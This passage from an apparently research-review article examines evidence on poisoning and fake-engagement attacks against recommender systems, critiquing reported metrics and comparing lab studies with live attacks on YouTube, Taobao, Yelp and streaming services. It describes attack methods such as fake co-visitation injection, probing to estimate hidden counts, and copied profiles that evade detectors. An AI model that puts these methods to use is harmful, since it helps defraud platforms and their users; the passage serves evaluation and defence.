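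Two models trained on the same clean data can give different recommendations, for example because training starts from random values. A gain smaller than this variation is weak evidence that an attack worked. Mao and colleagues' MovieLens results include two unpoisoned figures for each recommender, one alongside each budget, so a reader can compare the gains with the difference between those figures. The gains below are in percentage points.

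| Recommender | Unpoisoned HR@20, two figures | Difference | Gain from 3 fake profiles | Gain from 1 fake profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 5.36% and 5.82% | 0.47 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| ItemAE | 5.78% and 5.57% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Mult-VAE | 6.41% and 7.04% | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

In three of the six cases, the gain is smaller than the difference between the two unpoisoned figures. The 5.82 percent is probably a misprint, because the printed value, 5.8224, does not correspond to a whole number of hits out of 952, while 5.8824 corresponds to 56. Correcting it would make the WRMF gain from one profile look even weaker.

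The comparison with an older attack by Tang and colleagues is also unstable. The older attack scores zero in one table and 0.306 percent in another with similar settings. A reader who saw only the first table would conclude that it does not work at this budget.

Repeated runs are more informative. With 0.05 percent fake users, IndirectAD scored 0.186 ± 0.049 percent and the rival 0.153 ± 0.031 percent. These ranges overlap, but that alone doesn't prove the attacks are equally good, because many runs can reveal a small difference between noisy results. If the ± values were standard deviations from five runs each, the difference would be about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

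Two other results in the paper should also be treated with caution. In a comparison of list lengths, the unpoisoned WRMF model has an HR@10 of 0.0055 percent and an HR@20 of zero. An item in someone's top 10 is also in their top 20, so these figures can't describe the same run. When Mao and colleagues chose the trigger by a simpler popularity rule, the hit ratio with ten profiles fell from 1.1429 to 0.5268 percent. The second figure would be 5.5 hits out of 1,050, so the two figures may come from different groups or different numbers of runs.

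The main results also lack a random attack with the same number of profiles, so it is unclear how many of the twelve hits came from the choice of trigger and the optimization.

An unpoisoned baseline is just as important. In *RecAD*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran eight attacks in the same setup because differences in data and settings had made earlier comparisons unfair. The table gives their HR@10 results. WGAN, Leg-UP and AUSH use neural networks to generate fake profiles.

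| Attack | MovieLens 1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 | 0.0114 | 0.0000 |
| Random | 0.0050 | 0.0078 | 0.0000 |
| Average | 0.0016 | 0.0053 | 0.0085 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0059 | 0.0066 | 0.0050 |
| Segmented | 0.0069 | 0.0057 | 0.0397 |
| WGAN | 0.0023 | 0.0143 | 0.1646 |
| Leg-UP | 0.0094 | 0.0068 | 0.1847 |
| AUSH | 0.0071 | 0.0135 | 0.0583 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.0078 | 0.0187 | 0.0441 |

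On Yelp, five of the eight attacks left the target items in fewer top-ten lists than no attack did. Only AUSH and the attack by Tang and colleagues improved on the baseline in all three datasets. Without the no-attack baseline in the first row, a reader might mistake the random attack's 0.0078 on Yelp for a small success.

### What a detector's score means

Researchers often cite a detector's AUC as evidence that an attack is stealthy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake profile gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

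Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD against the detector from *Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015), which starts from suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion through the network of users and items. The detector's AUC was at most 0.22, and Mao and colleagues conclude that their attack is difficult to detect.

But an AUC of 0.22 is far from chance. The detector rated the fake profile as less suspicious than the genuine one in 78 percent of pairs. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.78, so the fake profiles differ from genuine ones in a way the detector can measure. The lower AUCs in the same test would exceed 0.78 when reversed.

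A platform that used this detector as designed would still miss the attack. Without known examples of IndirectAD profiles, it would have no reason to reverse the scores, and reversing them might hide other attacks. The result therefore shows that this detector fails against IndirectAD, but it doesn't show that the profiles look genuine. A mistake in the test, such as swapped labels, could also produce an AUC this low.

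"AUC" could also mean the area under a different curve, as some researchers use the term. That curve plots precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) against recall (the share of fakes that the detector flags). Random guessing would score about 0.0005 here, the share of fake profiles in the data, so a score of 0.22 would mean that the detector worked quite well.

The test of AlignPoison described earlier is better evidence of stealth, because the detector flagged about the same share of fake and genuine users.

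### False alarms and the share of fakes

A platform also needs to know the false-positive rate, the share of genuine users that a detector wrongly flags. Because genuine users greatly outnumber fakes, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

BayesDetector, one of the detectors Wang and colleagues tested, caught 91 percent of the fake profiles from one attack and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of genuine users, with a precision of 91.5 percent. These figures are consistent only if the test had about 64 fakes for every 100 genuine users. On a platform with one million genuine users and 5,000 fakes, the same detector would catch 4,550 fakes and flag 54,000 genuine users, so its precision would be about 8 percent.

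AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare fakes are. A reviewer can instead ask how many fakes a detector catches when it flags, say, 0.1 percent of genuine users, which would be 1,000 false alarms on the example platform. Many studies, including the crawling experiments by Aiolli and colleagues, don't give enough information to work this out.

Fang, Gong and Liu trained a separate detector for each attack on 800 fake and 800 genuine users, removed everyone it flagged, and measured the hit ratio again. With 58 fake profiles on Yelp, HR@10 fell from 0.2262 to 0.0474 (from 2,609 people to about 550). With 346 profiles, it fell only from 0.5429 to 0.3968. Their description of the attack as still effective is fair for the larger budget, but with 58 profiles the detector removed about four-fifths of the headline effect.

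They plotted the share of fake profiles that the detector missed, but not the share of genuine users it removed. With no attack, the target items' hit ratio was 0.0015 without the detector and 0.0010 with it, which suggests that removing genuine users also affected the recommendations.

### Why evading one detector proves little

Some detectors miss even simple attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SemiSAD caught none of the fake profiles from any of five attacks. Another detector, PCASelectUsers, caught none from the random and segmented attacks, which are about twenty years old. Evading either detector is therefore not evidence that a new attack is stealthier than the old ones.

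Their comparison also included FAP, a detector that the documentation of Coder-Yu's detection software identifies as the *Catch the Black Sheep* method. FAP caught between 18 and 34 percent of the fakes from three neural attacks and 97 percent of those from the segmented attack. In the segmented test, it also flagged about a third of genuine users. Some of these figures are inconsistent with each other, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that FAP's performance depends heavily on the attack.

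Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) give a clearer example in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*. They tested detectors that look for fake profiles in the vectors a recommender learns. The detectors' AUC was between 0.936 and 1 against random, average and bandwagon attacks and against profiles generated by a neural network. When the researchers changed the attack so that each fake profile copied a real user's items and ratings and added one to three target items, the AUC on MovieLens 1M fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.

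Swarup and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method that ignored the learned vectors and matched each profile to the one with the most similar set of items. Copied profiles were almost identical to their originals, so this method detected them with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97. Average precision, which averages the detector's precision each time it finds another fake, was only 0.50 to 0.57, so there would still have been many false alarms.

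The results also varied between datasets. The copying attack reduced the AUC to about 0.81 on a set of musical instrument reviews and from 0.88 to 0.85 on a set of DVD ratings. Swarup and colleagues could not explain the differences by catalogue size or the number of ratings per user.

An attack can also look easier to detect than it should. A model that uses the order of interactions had an AUC of almost 1 on the instrument data because the researchers' attack code put the target items last in every profile, at regular intervals. The AUC fell to 0.90 after they corrected this. A detector may therefore be recognizing a flaw in the simulation that a careful attacker would avoid.

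Researchers can reduce these problems by testing several kinds of detector. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) uses three. They should also include a detector designed for the new attack. Mao and colleagues suggest looking for sudden increases in how often two items appear together, which might expose the link between trigger and target, but they leave this test for future work.

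Measuring the hit ratio after removing suspicious accounts also helps. When Wang and colleagues did this using the detector PCASelectUsers, the target items of two attacks ranked higher than they had before the removal. The detector had missed nearly all the fake accounts and removed some genuine users, whose data may have been lowering the targets' rankings.

### Choices that raise the reported score

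The choice of target item has a large effect on the reported success rate. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) defines long-tail items as those with no more than three interactions. Ten fake profiles would supply at least 77 percent of the interactions for such an item. But obscure targets don't always give higher hit ratios, because they start further down users' recommendation lists. Tang and colleagues found them harder to promote in most of their tests. Researchers who report only one level of popularity may have chosen the one where their attack works best.

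Comparisons for popular targets can also look impressive. For items in the top 5 percent by popularity, Mao and colleagues write that IndirectAD's effect on ItemAE was more than five times the rival's, based on gains of 0.39 and 0.07 percentage points.

A longer list also raises the hit ratio. On the Amazon games data, the attack by Tang and colleagues put its target item in the top ten for 4.4 percent of users and in the top 50 for 42.8 percent. The second figure makes the same attack look almost ten times as strong, but few shoppers may look at 50 recommendations. Mao and colleagues defend their hit ratio of around 1 percent by calling the top 20 a stringent test, but the Yelp study used the stricter top ten.

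Two studies that both use Yelp data may be using very different datasets, because filtering changes both the number of users and the baseline. The Yelp data in Wang and colleagues' comparison has 54,632 users, each with at least ten interactions, and an unpoisoned HR@10 of 0.0114. The Yelp data behind the reported 150-fold rise has 11,534 users and a baseline of 0.0015. If that attack had reached the same HR@10 of 0.2262 from the higher baseline, the rise would have been about 20-fold.

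Researchers can also choose which result to put in the abstract. At 0.5 percent fake users, the attack by Fang, Gong and Liu produced an 89-fold rise on Amazon music data, compared with 150-fold on Yelp. Sometimes the choice even determines whether an attack appears to work. On MovieLens 1M, Leg-UP got the targets into more top-10 lists (HR@10 rose from 0.0050 to 0.0094) but fewer top-50 lists (HR@50 fell from 0.0297 to 0.0283), so either figure alone would be misleading.

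### Do published results overstate or understate the danger?

Some researchers think earlier studies made poisoning look easier than it is. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on recommenders that keep data distributed among users, describes earlier attacks as generally limited in effect and dependent on unrealistic access to data.

Yang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar criticism. They argue that tests with impractical attacks "may overestimate the robustness" of recommenders. An attack that works only on the model it was designed for will fail against others and make them look safe, even though a better attack might succeed. But they also argue that attackers with all the data appear better at escaping detection than they would be in practice, so their paper supports both conclusions.

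Both papers introduce new attacks, which creates an incentive to emphasize the weaknesses of older ones. The experimental evidence is more useful, but it is also mixed.

| Evidence | Effect on the apparent danger |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues found that earlier attacks used imprecise optimization | Understates it |
| With 35 fake profiles on Yelp, the newer attack reached an HR@10 of 0.0643 and Li and colleagues' two attacks reached 0.0224 and 0.0261 | Tests using the older attacks understate it |
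| Detectors that were almost perfect against simple attacks fell to chance against copied profiles in Swarup and colleagues' test | Tests using simple attacks understate it |
| Six of eight attacks failed to beat the baseline on at least one dataset in Wang and colleagues' comparison | Reporting only the best dataset overstates it |
| Two attacks became stronger as Wang and colleagues gave them more data | Full-knowledge tests overstate it for outsiders |
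| Several of IndirectAD's gains were smaller than the variation between unpoisoned results | Reporting small gains without repeated runs may overstate it |

These findings are compatible. Weak optimization and simple attacks make researchers underestimate the worst case, while generous data access and selective reporting make them overestimate what a typical outsider would achieve.

The Yelp study may contain both kinds of error. A stronger attack with the same 58 accounts might have reached more than 2,609 people, and an outsider with less data might have reached far fewer.

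## Comparing the assumptions with attacks on live platforms

Researchers experimenting on a public dataset can give the attacker any knowledge and any number of accounts, but an attacker on a live service has to work with what the platform shows, and the platform decides which interactions to count. Researchers have run a few tests under these live conditions, and some cases of real offenders are documented. Few of the attackers in these tests and cases resemble the one in a typical poisoning study.

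### Changing what one person sees

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) tested attacks on YouTube, Google's search engine and Amazon that used no fake profiles. A web page controlled by the attacker made each visitor's browser send false views or searches to the service, which added them to the visitor's history. The service then used this false history to personalize the visitor's results.

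| Service | What the researchers tried to promote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | Videos from 100 popular channels | Appeared in every test |
| YouTube, 22 volunteers' accounts | Videos from one less popular channel | 14 volunteers (64%) saw one beside each of three videos they watched |
| Google, using recent searches | 2,136 web pages | 729 (34%) moved up within the first page or onto it |
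| Google, using long-term history | 15,979 web pages | 931 (6%) did so and stayed there for 20 more searches |
| Amazon, new accounts | 3,200 bestsellers | About 78% appeared on the home page |
| Amazon, new accounts | 3,000 random products | Success fell with popularity |

New accounts were the easiest targets because they had no history to compete with the false entries. Among ten volunteers who shared their YouTube histories, the attack tended to work less well on people who had watched more videos, though it succeeded almost 80 percent of the time on one account with nearly 3,500 views in its history. On Google, an attack that used recent searches affected results for only ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first.

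These attackers needed a rough idea of how each service personalized its results, which they got from published papers and their own experiments. They didn't need the rating matrix or any accounts of their own, but they could reach only people who visited their page. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many fake profiles it takes to change other people's recommendations.

In a more relevant part of the YouTube test, Xing and colleagues uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other, which produced 65 views of the first and 68 of the second. When the researchers then added the first video to a new account's history, YouTube recommended the second, which took the top place beside 80 of 114 test videos. Fewer than 70 views of each video were enough for YouTube to treat the two as related, though neither had any other viewers.

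### Making two items look related

Many sites show a list of related items on each item's page, such as "people also viewed". These lists often depend on co-visitation, meaning that the same person viewed two items close together. The site counts co-visits for each pair of items and recommends the items with the strongest links to the one on the page. Anyone who opens the page may see the list, so false co-visits can affect people the attacker has had no contact with.

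Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked these lists on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They measured success by "user impression", the probability that a random visitor to the site will see the target item. The attacker tries to raise it by getting the target into the lists of other items, called anchors. If an anchor attracts one in 10,000 of the site's visits, getting into its list adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the target's user impression.

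One example of the attack uses a network of five items. Items 1 and 4 both lead to item 2, and the attacker wants them to lead to item 3. The attacker adds ten fake co-visits between items 1 and 3, then ten between items 3 and 4. Each fake co-visit also adds a view to both items.

If the site divides a pair's co-visits by the product of the two items' view counts, the formula given for YouTube, then item 1's views affect every candidate on its page equally. The order therefore depends on each candidate's co-visits with item 1 divided by the candidate's views. The starting values are the counts in the example minus the fake visits.

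| | Before | After the first ten | After the second ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of item 3 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| Co-visits with item 1 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Co-visits with item 4 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Item 3's score on item 1's page | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Item 3's score on item 4's page | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The second batch undoes part of the first batch's effect, because it makes item 3 more popular without linking it to item 1. On item 4's page, item 3 ends with a lower score than it had at the start, yet the example shows it entering both lists. With this formula, item 3 could have entered item 4's list only by passing the site's popularity threshold, which excludes items with too few views.

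Attackers therefore have to decide which anchors to use and how many visits to give each, which Yang, Gong and Cai treat as an optimization problem. As with star ratings, the number of users on the platform doesn't appear in the scores.

### Estimating what the site doesn't show

Yang, Gong and Cai define three levels of attacker knowledge.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
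| High | Recommendation lists, all co-visit counts and the popularity threshold | An insider |
| Medium | Recommendation lists and each item's view count | An outsider on YouTube |
| Low | Recommendation lists only | An outsider on Amazon or eBay |

An attacker with less knowledge can estimate the missing numbers from public information. For example, the attacker can publish a probe item and see how many co-visits it needs to enter another item's list. If six are enough, the items already in the list probably have at least six each. A low-knowledge attacker first estimates view counts and then uses them to estimate co-visits.

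The estimates are crude, and a platform can make them worse by publishing rounded figures, such as "3500+" or "2000+" for a video with 3,827 views. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues object in *Reverse Attack* that the low-knowledge version works only on a simplified recommender.

In the live tests, Yang, Gong and Cai added co-visits, waited 48 to 72 hours, checked the lists and repeated this for about 21 days, which left time for only seven to ten rounds.

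They report that the attack worked on the live services. A later test shows how much the success rate can vary between platforms. In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (2019), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues made fake co-visits for a week or two on YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the Chinese app store 360. They paired each target with one anchor and checked whether the target entered the anchor's list.

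| Service | Visits without logging in, effect on the list everyone sees | Logged-in visits, effect on that account's own list |
|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 pairs | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average, over nine accounts |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

A success rate measured on one platform doesn't carry over to another, and it may not hold over time. Yelp resisted this attack almost completely, although it was one of the services tested in 2017. Yelp may have changed its system, but the two teams also chose their items differently.

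On YouTube, the seven anchor videos that the attack affected averaged 75,700 views, compared with 2.43 million for all 100 anchors. The successful attacks therefore mostly reached the audiences of less-watched videos. A hit also means only that the target appeared in one video's recommendation list, a much weaker result than entering the top ten for a large share of users.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had a higher success rate with a more visible method. They used nine accounts to like and comment on both videos in each of 100 pairs, and 15 of the target videos entered the recommendations that all viewers see beside the anchor video. The anchor videos averaged three million views. If the accounts caused this, nine profiles influenced YouTube's recommendations for some very popular videos.

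The test doesn't establish that the attacks put the targets on the lists. The researchers checked that each target was missing beforehand, but they don't report how often targets entered the lists of similar pairs that nobody attacked. Related-video lists change even without an attack, and the researchers had deliberately paired similar videos, so chance could account for some or even all of YouTube's 7 and 15 percent, though it is unlikely to explain the 82 percent on the app store.

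### An audit of fake views

A fake visit can influence recommendations only if the platform counts it. Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues, in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals* (2016), tested whether YouTube, Vimeo, Dailymotion, Myvideo.de and TV UOL counted fake views. They uploaded videos, generated automated views of them and compared the number generated with the number each site counted. The basic test made 100, 400 or 500 views a day from a single internet address for eight days. This pattern was easy to recognize, because in two sets of records from an internet provider, no address had more than 100 views of one video in a day.

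Only YouTube penalized the fake views effectively. The other four sites left too many in their public counts. YouTube was less reliable when the views came from many addresses or varied in other simple ways. A study that takes its detection rate from YouTube may therefore overestimate the defences of smaller sites. Studies that test only a crude bot may also overestimate YouTube's own defences.

The audit also measured how often the platforms wrongly left out views by real people. YouTube left out 10.3 percent of views by paid crowd workers, and Dailymotion left out 12.2 percent. For visitors from social media, the figures were 2.4 percent and 10.9 percent.

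These results come from live services, but they concern view counters, and Marciel and colleagues did not check whether the fake views changed any recommendations. They found that even within YouTube, different counters treated the same views differently. The counter for views that earn advertising money kept at least 75 percent more fake views than the public counter. The recommender may use different rules from both.

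### A surrogate built from live recommendations

The 2021 study by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues combines a live test with a simulation. The attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the historical data. They browse the site as an ordinary user, record what it recommends, and train a surrogate model to estimate which items the recommender treats as similar. They then use the surrogate to plan the attack and transfer it to the site.

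The researchers carried out only the first half of this on live services. They collected recommendations from several websites and found that the surrogate's representation of the items correlated highly with the original recommender's. For ethical reasons, they tested the attack itself only on datasets, where it worked against all nine recommender algorithms they tried and outperformed earlier attacks that had been given both the algorithm and the training data.

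The live half suggests that an outsider can learn a good deal about item similarity without seeing any of the rating matrix. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from public pages on four services, where the number of recommendations two items had in common was the best predictor of whether one appeared in the other's list. Their test was easy, because it compared recommended pairs with random pairs, which usually have little in common.

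The simulated half does not test whether a platform would accept the fake interactions. A reader who sees "real-world websites" in such a paper should check whether the researchers attacked the websites or only collected data from them.

### Sellers who attach products to bestsellers

Real sellers use a simple attack that works much like AlignPoison and IndirectAD, the attacks described earlier that pair the target with a trigger item. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this attack, called "Ride Item's Coattails". Fake clicks on a popular product and a low-quality one make the two look related, so the shop recommends the low-quality product to people interested in the popular one. This attack needs no surrogate model, because anyone can see which products are popular.

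In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this a common form of fraud on Taobao. Groups of crowd workers supply the clicks. The team, which includes researchers at Taobao's owner, Alibaba, analyses two sets of real shopping data in which experts labelled some of the links between customers and products as fraudulent or legitimate.

| | Taobao data | Competition data |
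|---|---|---|
| Customers | 996,090 | 532,345 |
| Customer–product links | 3,085,653 | 1,050,000 |
| Labelled fraudulent | 0.62% (about 19,100) | 2.86% (about 30,000) |
| Labelled legitimate | 3.53% | 11.43% |
| No label | 95.85% | 85.71% |

The paper counts fraudulent links, not the accounts behind them. Each of those accounts has at least one labelled link, so at most about 19,100 accounts were responsible in the Taobao data, or 1.9 percent of customers. In the competition data, the maximum is 5.6 percent. If each fraudster clicked three popular products and one target, as in the paper's illustration, the shares would be about 0.5 percent in the Taobao data and 1.4 percent in the competition data.

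These figures are close to the one to five percent in poisoning studies, but they combine the fraud of every seller in the data. A single seller would account for only part of it, possibly a very small part. The true total could also be higher, because most links have no label. Across the whole platform, it could be lower if the samples contain more fraud than usual.

Coordinated clicks are easier to find than single ones. A simple method that looks for densely linked groups of customers and products scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed fraud against false alarms. Yu and colleagues' new detector scored 0.95, and 92.5 percent of its alarms were correct. But fraud made up about 15 percent of the labelled links. If only 0.62 percent of all links were fraudulent and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 31 percent of its alarms would be correct.

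The cases show that people attempt this kind of poisoning on a large shop and consider it worth paying for. Neither paper reports how many extra recommendations or sales the sellers gained, so we can't tell from them how well it works.

### Paid reviews and borrowed viewers

Other offenders avoid fake accounts by paying genuine users. In groups on Facebook, WeChat and the Chinese social network Douban, sellers offer rewards to customers who will review their products. Each reviewer has an established account with a real history. In a recommender that learns from reviews, these accounts resemble the copied profiles that defeated several detectors in the previous section, but the seller doesn't have to copy any profiles.

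Video promoters have used real viewers on a much larger scale. Kuchhal and Li (2022), in *A View into YouTube View Fraud*, studied 123Movies, a popular pirate streaming site that made visitors watch a YouTube video before their film. Promoters paid an advertising network for these views. The researchers collected the videos for nine months and tracked the view counts of about 150,000 of them, from roughly 75,000 channels.

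The videos gained views at first, but most later lost a substantial number, sometimes within a week. Kuchhal and Li suggest that the buyers saw little benefit, since most channels took part only once or for a few days. They couldn't separate bought views from genuine ones, so they don't attribute any particular gain or loss to the scheme. The scheme's videos also included "Despacito", which already had 6.9 billion views, so a video's appearance there is weak evidence that its owner paid for it.

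The network seems to have operated for years anyway, so new buyers presumably replaced the disappointed ones. That makes it risky to judge whether an attack works by whether people pay for it.

YouTube may have added the video to the real viewing histories of visitors who were logged in. These histories differ widely, so the views would have worked like a random attack, as the rented engagement described earlier does.

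### A streaming fraud with about a thousand accounts

US prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith in September 2024 with using automated accounts to play songs he controlled, many of them generated with AI. According to the indictment, Smith noted in 2017 that he had 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. At his estimate of half a cent per play, those roughly 661,000 daily plays would earn about $1.2 million a year. Prosecutors put his total royalties at more than $10 million.

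This scheme needed few accounts because each play earned money directly, while a poisoning attack earns nothing until the recommender changes and a real person responds. According to prosecutors, Smith also spread the plays over thousands of songs so that none would attract attention, the opposite of what someone promoting a single item wants. Spreading the plays this way would have left each song with little weight in a recommender.

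The next table compares the known numbers with the budgets in poisoning studies. The user counts in the first three rows are round figures for illustration.

| Case | Accounts or viewers | Users | Share | A 1% attack would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking two new YouTube videos | Fewer than 70 | 1 billion | Less than 0.00001% | 10 million |
| Likes and comments on YouTube | 9 | 1 billion | 0.000001% | 10 million |
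| Streaming case | 1,040 | 100 million | 0.001% | 1 million |
| Taobao data, all labelled fraud | At most 19,100 | 996,090 | At most 1.9% | 9,961 |
| Competition data, all labelled fraud | At most 30,000 | 532,345 | At most 5.6% | 5,323 |

In each of the first three cases, the fake accounts would be far below 1 percent of a large platform's users. Smith's accounts would equal 1 percent of the users on a service with 104,000. By contrast, Yu and colleagues simulated an attack with the share of fake accounts set to 30 percent when they tested their detector on a second kind of fraud, in which fake accounts rate products.

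The small numbers don't prove that small attacks are enough to manipulate a recommender. In the first case, the promoted item had no competition. The second case had no comparison group, and the attack in the third could succeed without changing any recommendations.

### How the attackers differ

| | Typical poisoning study | Live tests by researchers | Known offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Much or all of the rating matrix, often the algorithm | Public lists and counts, published descriptions | Which items are popular |
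| Budget | 1 to 5% of users | A few accounts, or visits without accounts | About a thousand accounts, groups of paid workers, or real viewers |
| Method | Filler items chosen by optimization | Repeated visits to chosen pairs of items | Clicks on bestsellers, paid reviews, bought views, constant streaming |
| Aim | Reach many users' top K | Enter one list or one person's results | Sales, visible popularity or royalties |

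The biggest difference between the knowledge assumed in research and that used in live attacks is the rating matrix. None of the live tests used one, and the published accounts of the offenders don't mention one. This fits the earlier finding that random attacks often achieve much of an optimized attack's gain. If bestseller lists and paid clicks produce enough sales, a seller has little reason to collect millions of ratings and train a surrogate.

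Most poisoning studies add new accounts with invented histories, but the paid reviewers and 123Movies visitors in the table had real histories that included one item somebody had paid to add. The simulated music fans who each added one song to a playlist resemble these people more closely than standard fake profiles do. A platform that tests its defences only against new accounts may miss attacks that use real ones.

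Someone who buys views may want a high view count to impress customers or sponsors. If so, the number of views bought is weak evidence of how many interactions it takes to change a recommender.

### Undetected attacks and older systems

The known attacks are the ones that someone noticed. Alibaba's experts were more likely to label large, dense groups than a few careful accounts, and prosecutors tend to bring cases that involve a lot of money. A competent attacker who used 200 varied accounts to promote one product would probably appear in neither Alibaba's labels nor court records. Optimized attacks are therefore rare among the cases that outsiders have documented, but they may not be rare overall.

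Failed attempts are also missing from the published record. If thousands of sellers tried a few fake clicks and gave up, nobody would write a paper about them, and the reported cases would make the method look more profitable than it is. No one can tell which of these two gaps is larger.

Researchers limited the number of accounts in their tests and promoted harmless items to avoid affecting real users, so their budgets reflect ethical limits rather than an attacker's resources. The result of zero out of 50 on Yelp comes from one modest attempt, and a better-funded attacker might have done better.

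The systems have also changed. When Xing and colleagues attacked YouTube, it relied heavily on which videos people watched together, and they acknowledged that each service they attacked could stop them with fairly simple steps. Many large platforms now use neural networks that learn from much longer histories, and some update within minutes, whereas Yang, Gong and Cai allowed two to three days for updates. Detection has probably improved, but attackers can now use language models to write varied profiles and reviews.

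Platforms could provide the best evidence because they know which interactions were used in training and could add labelled fake accounts to a copy of the live system without affecting customers. None of the studies described here reports such a test.
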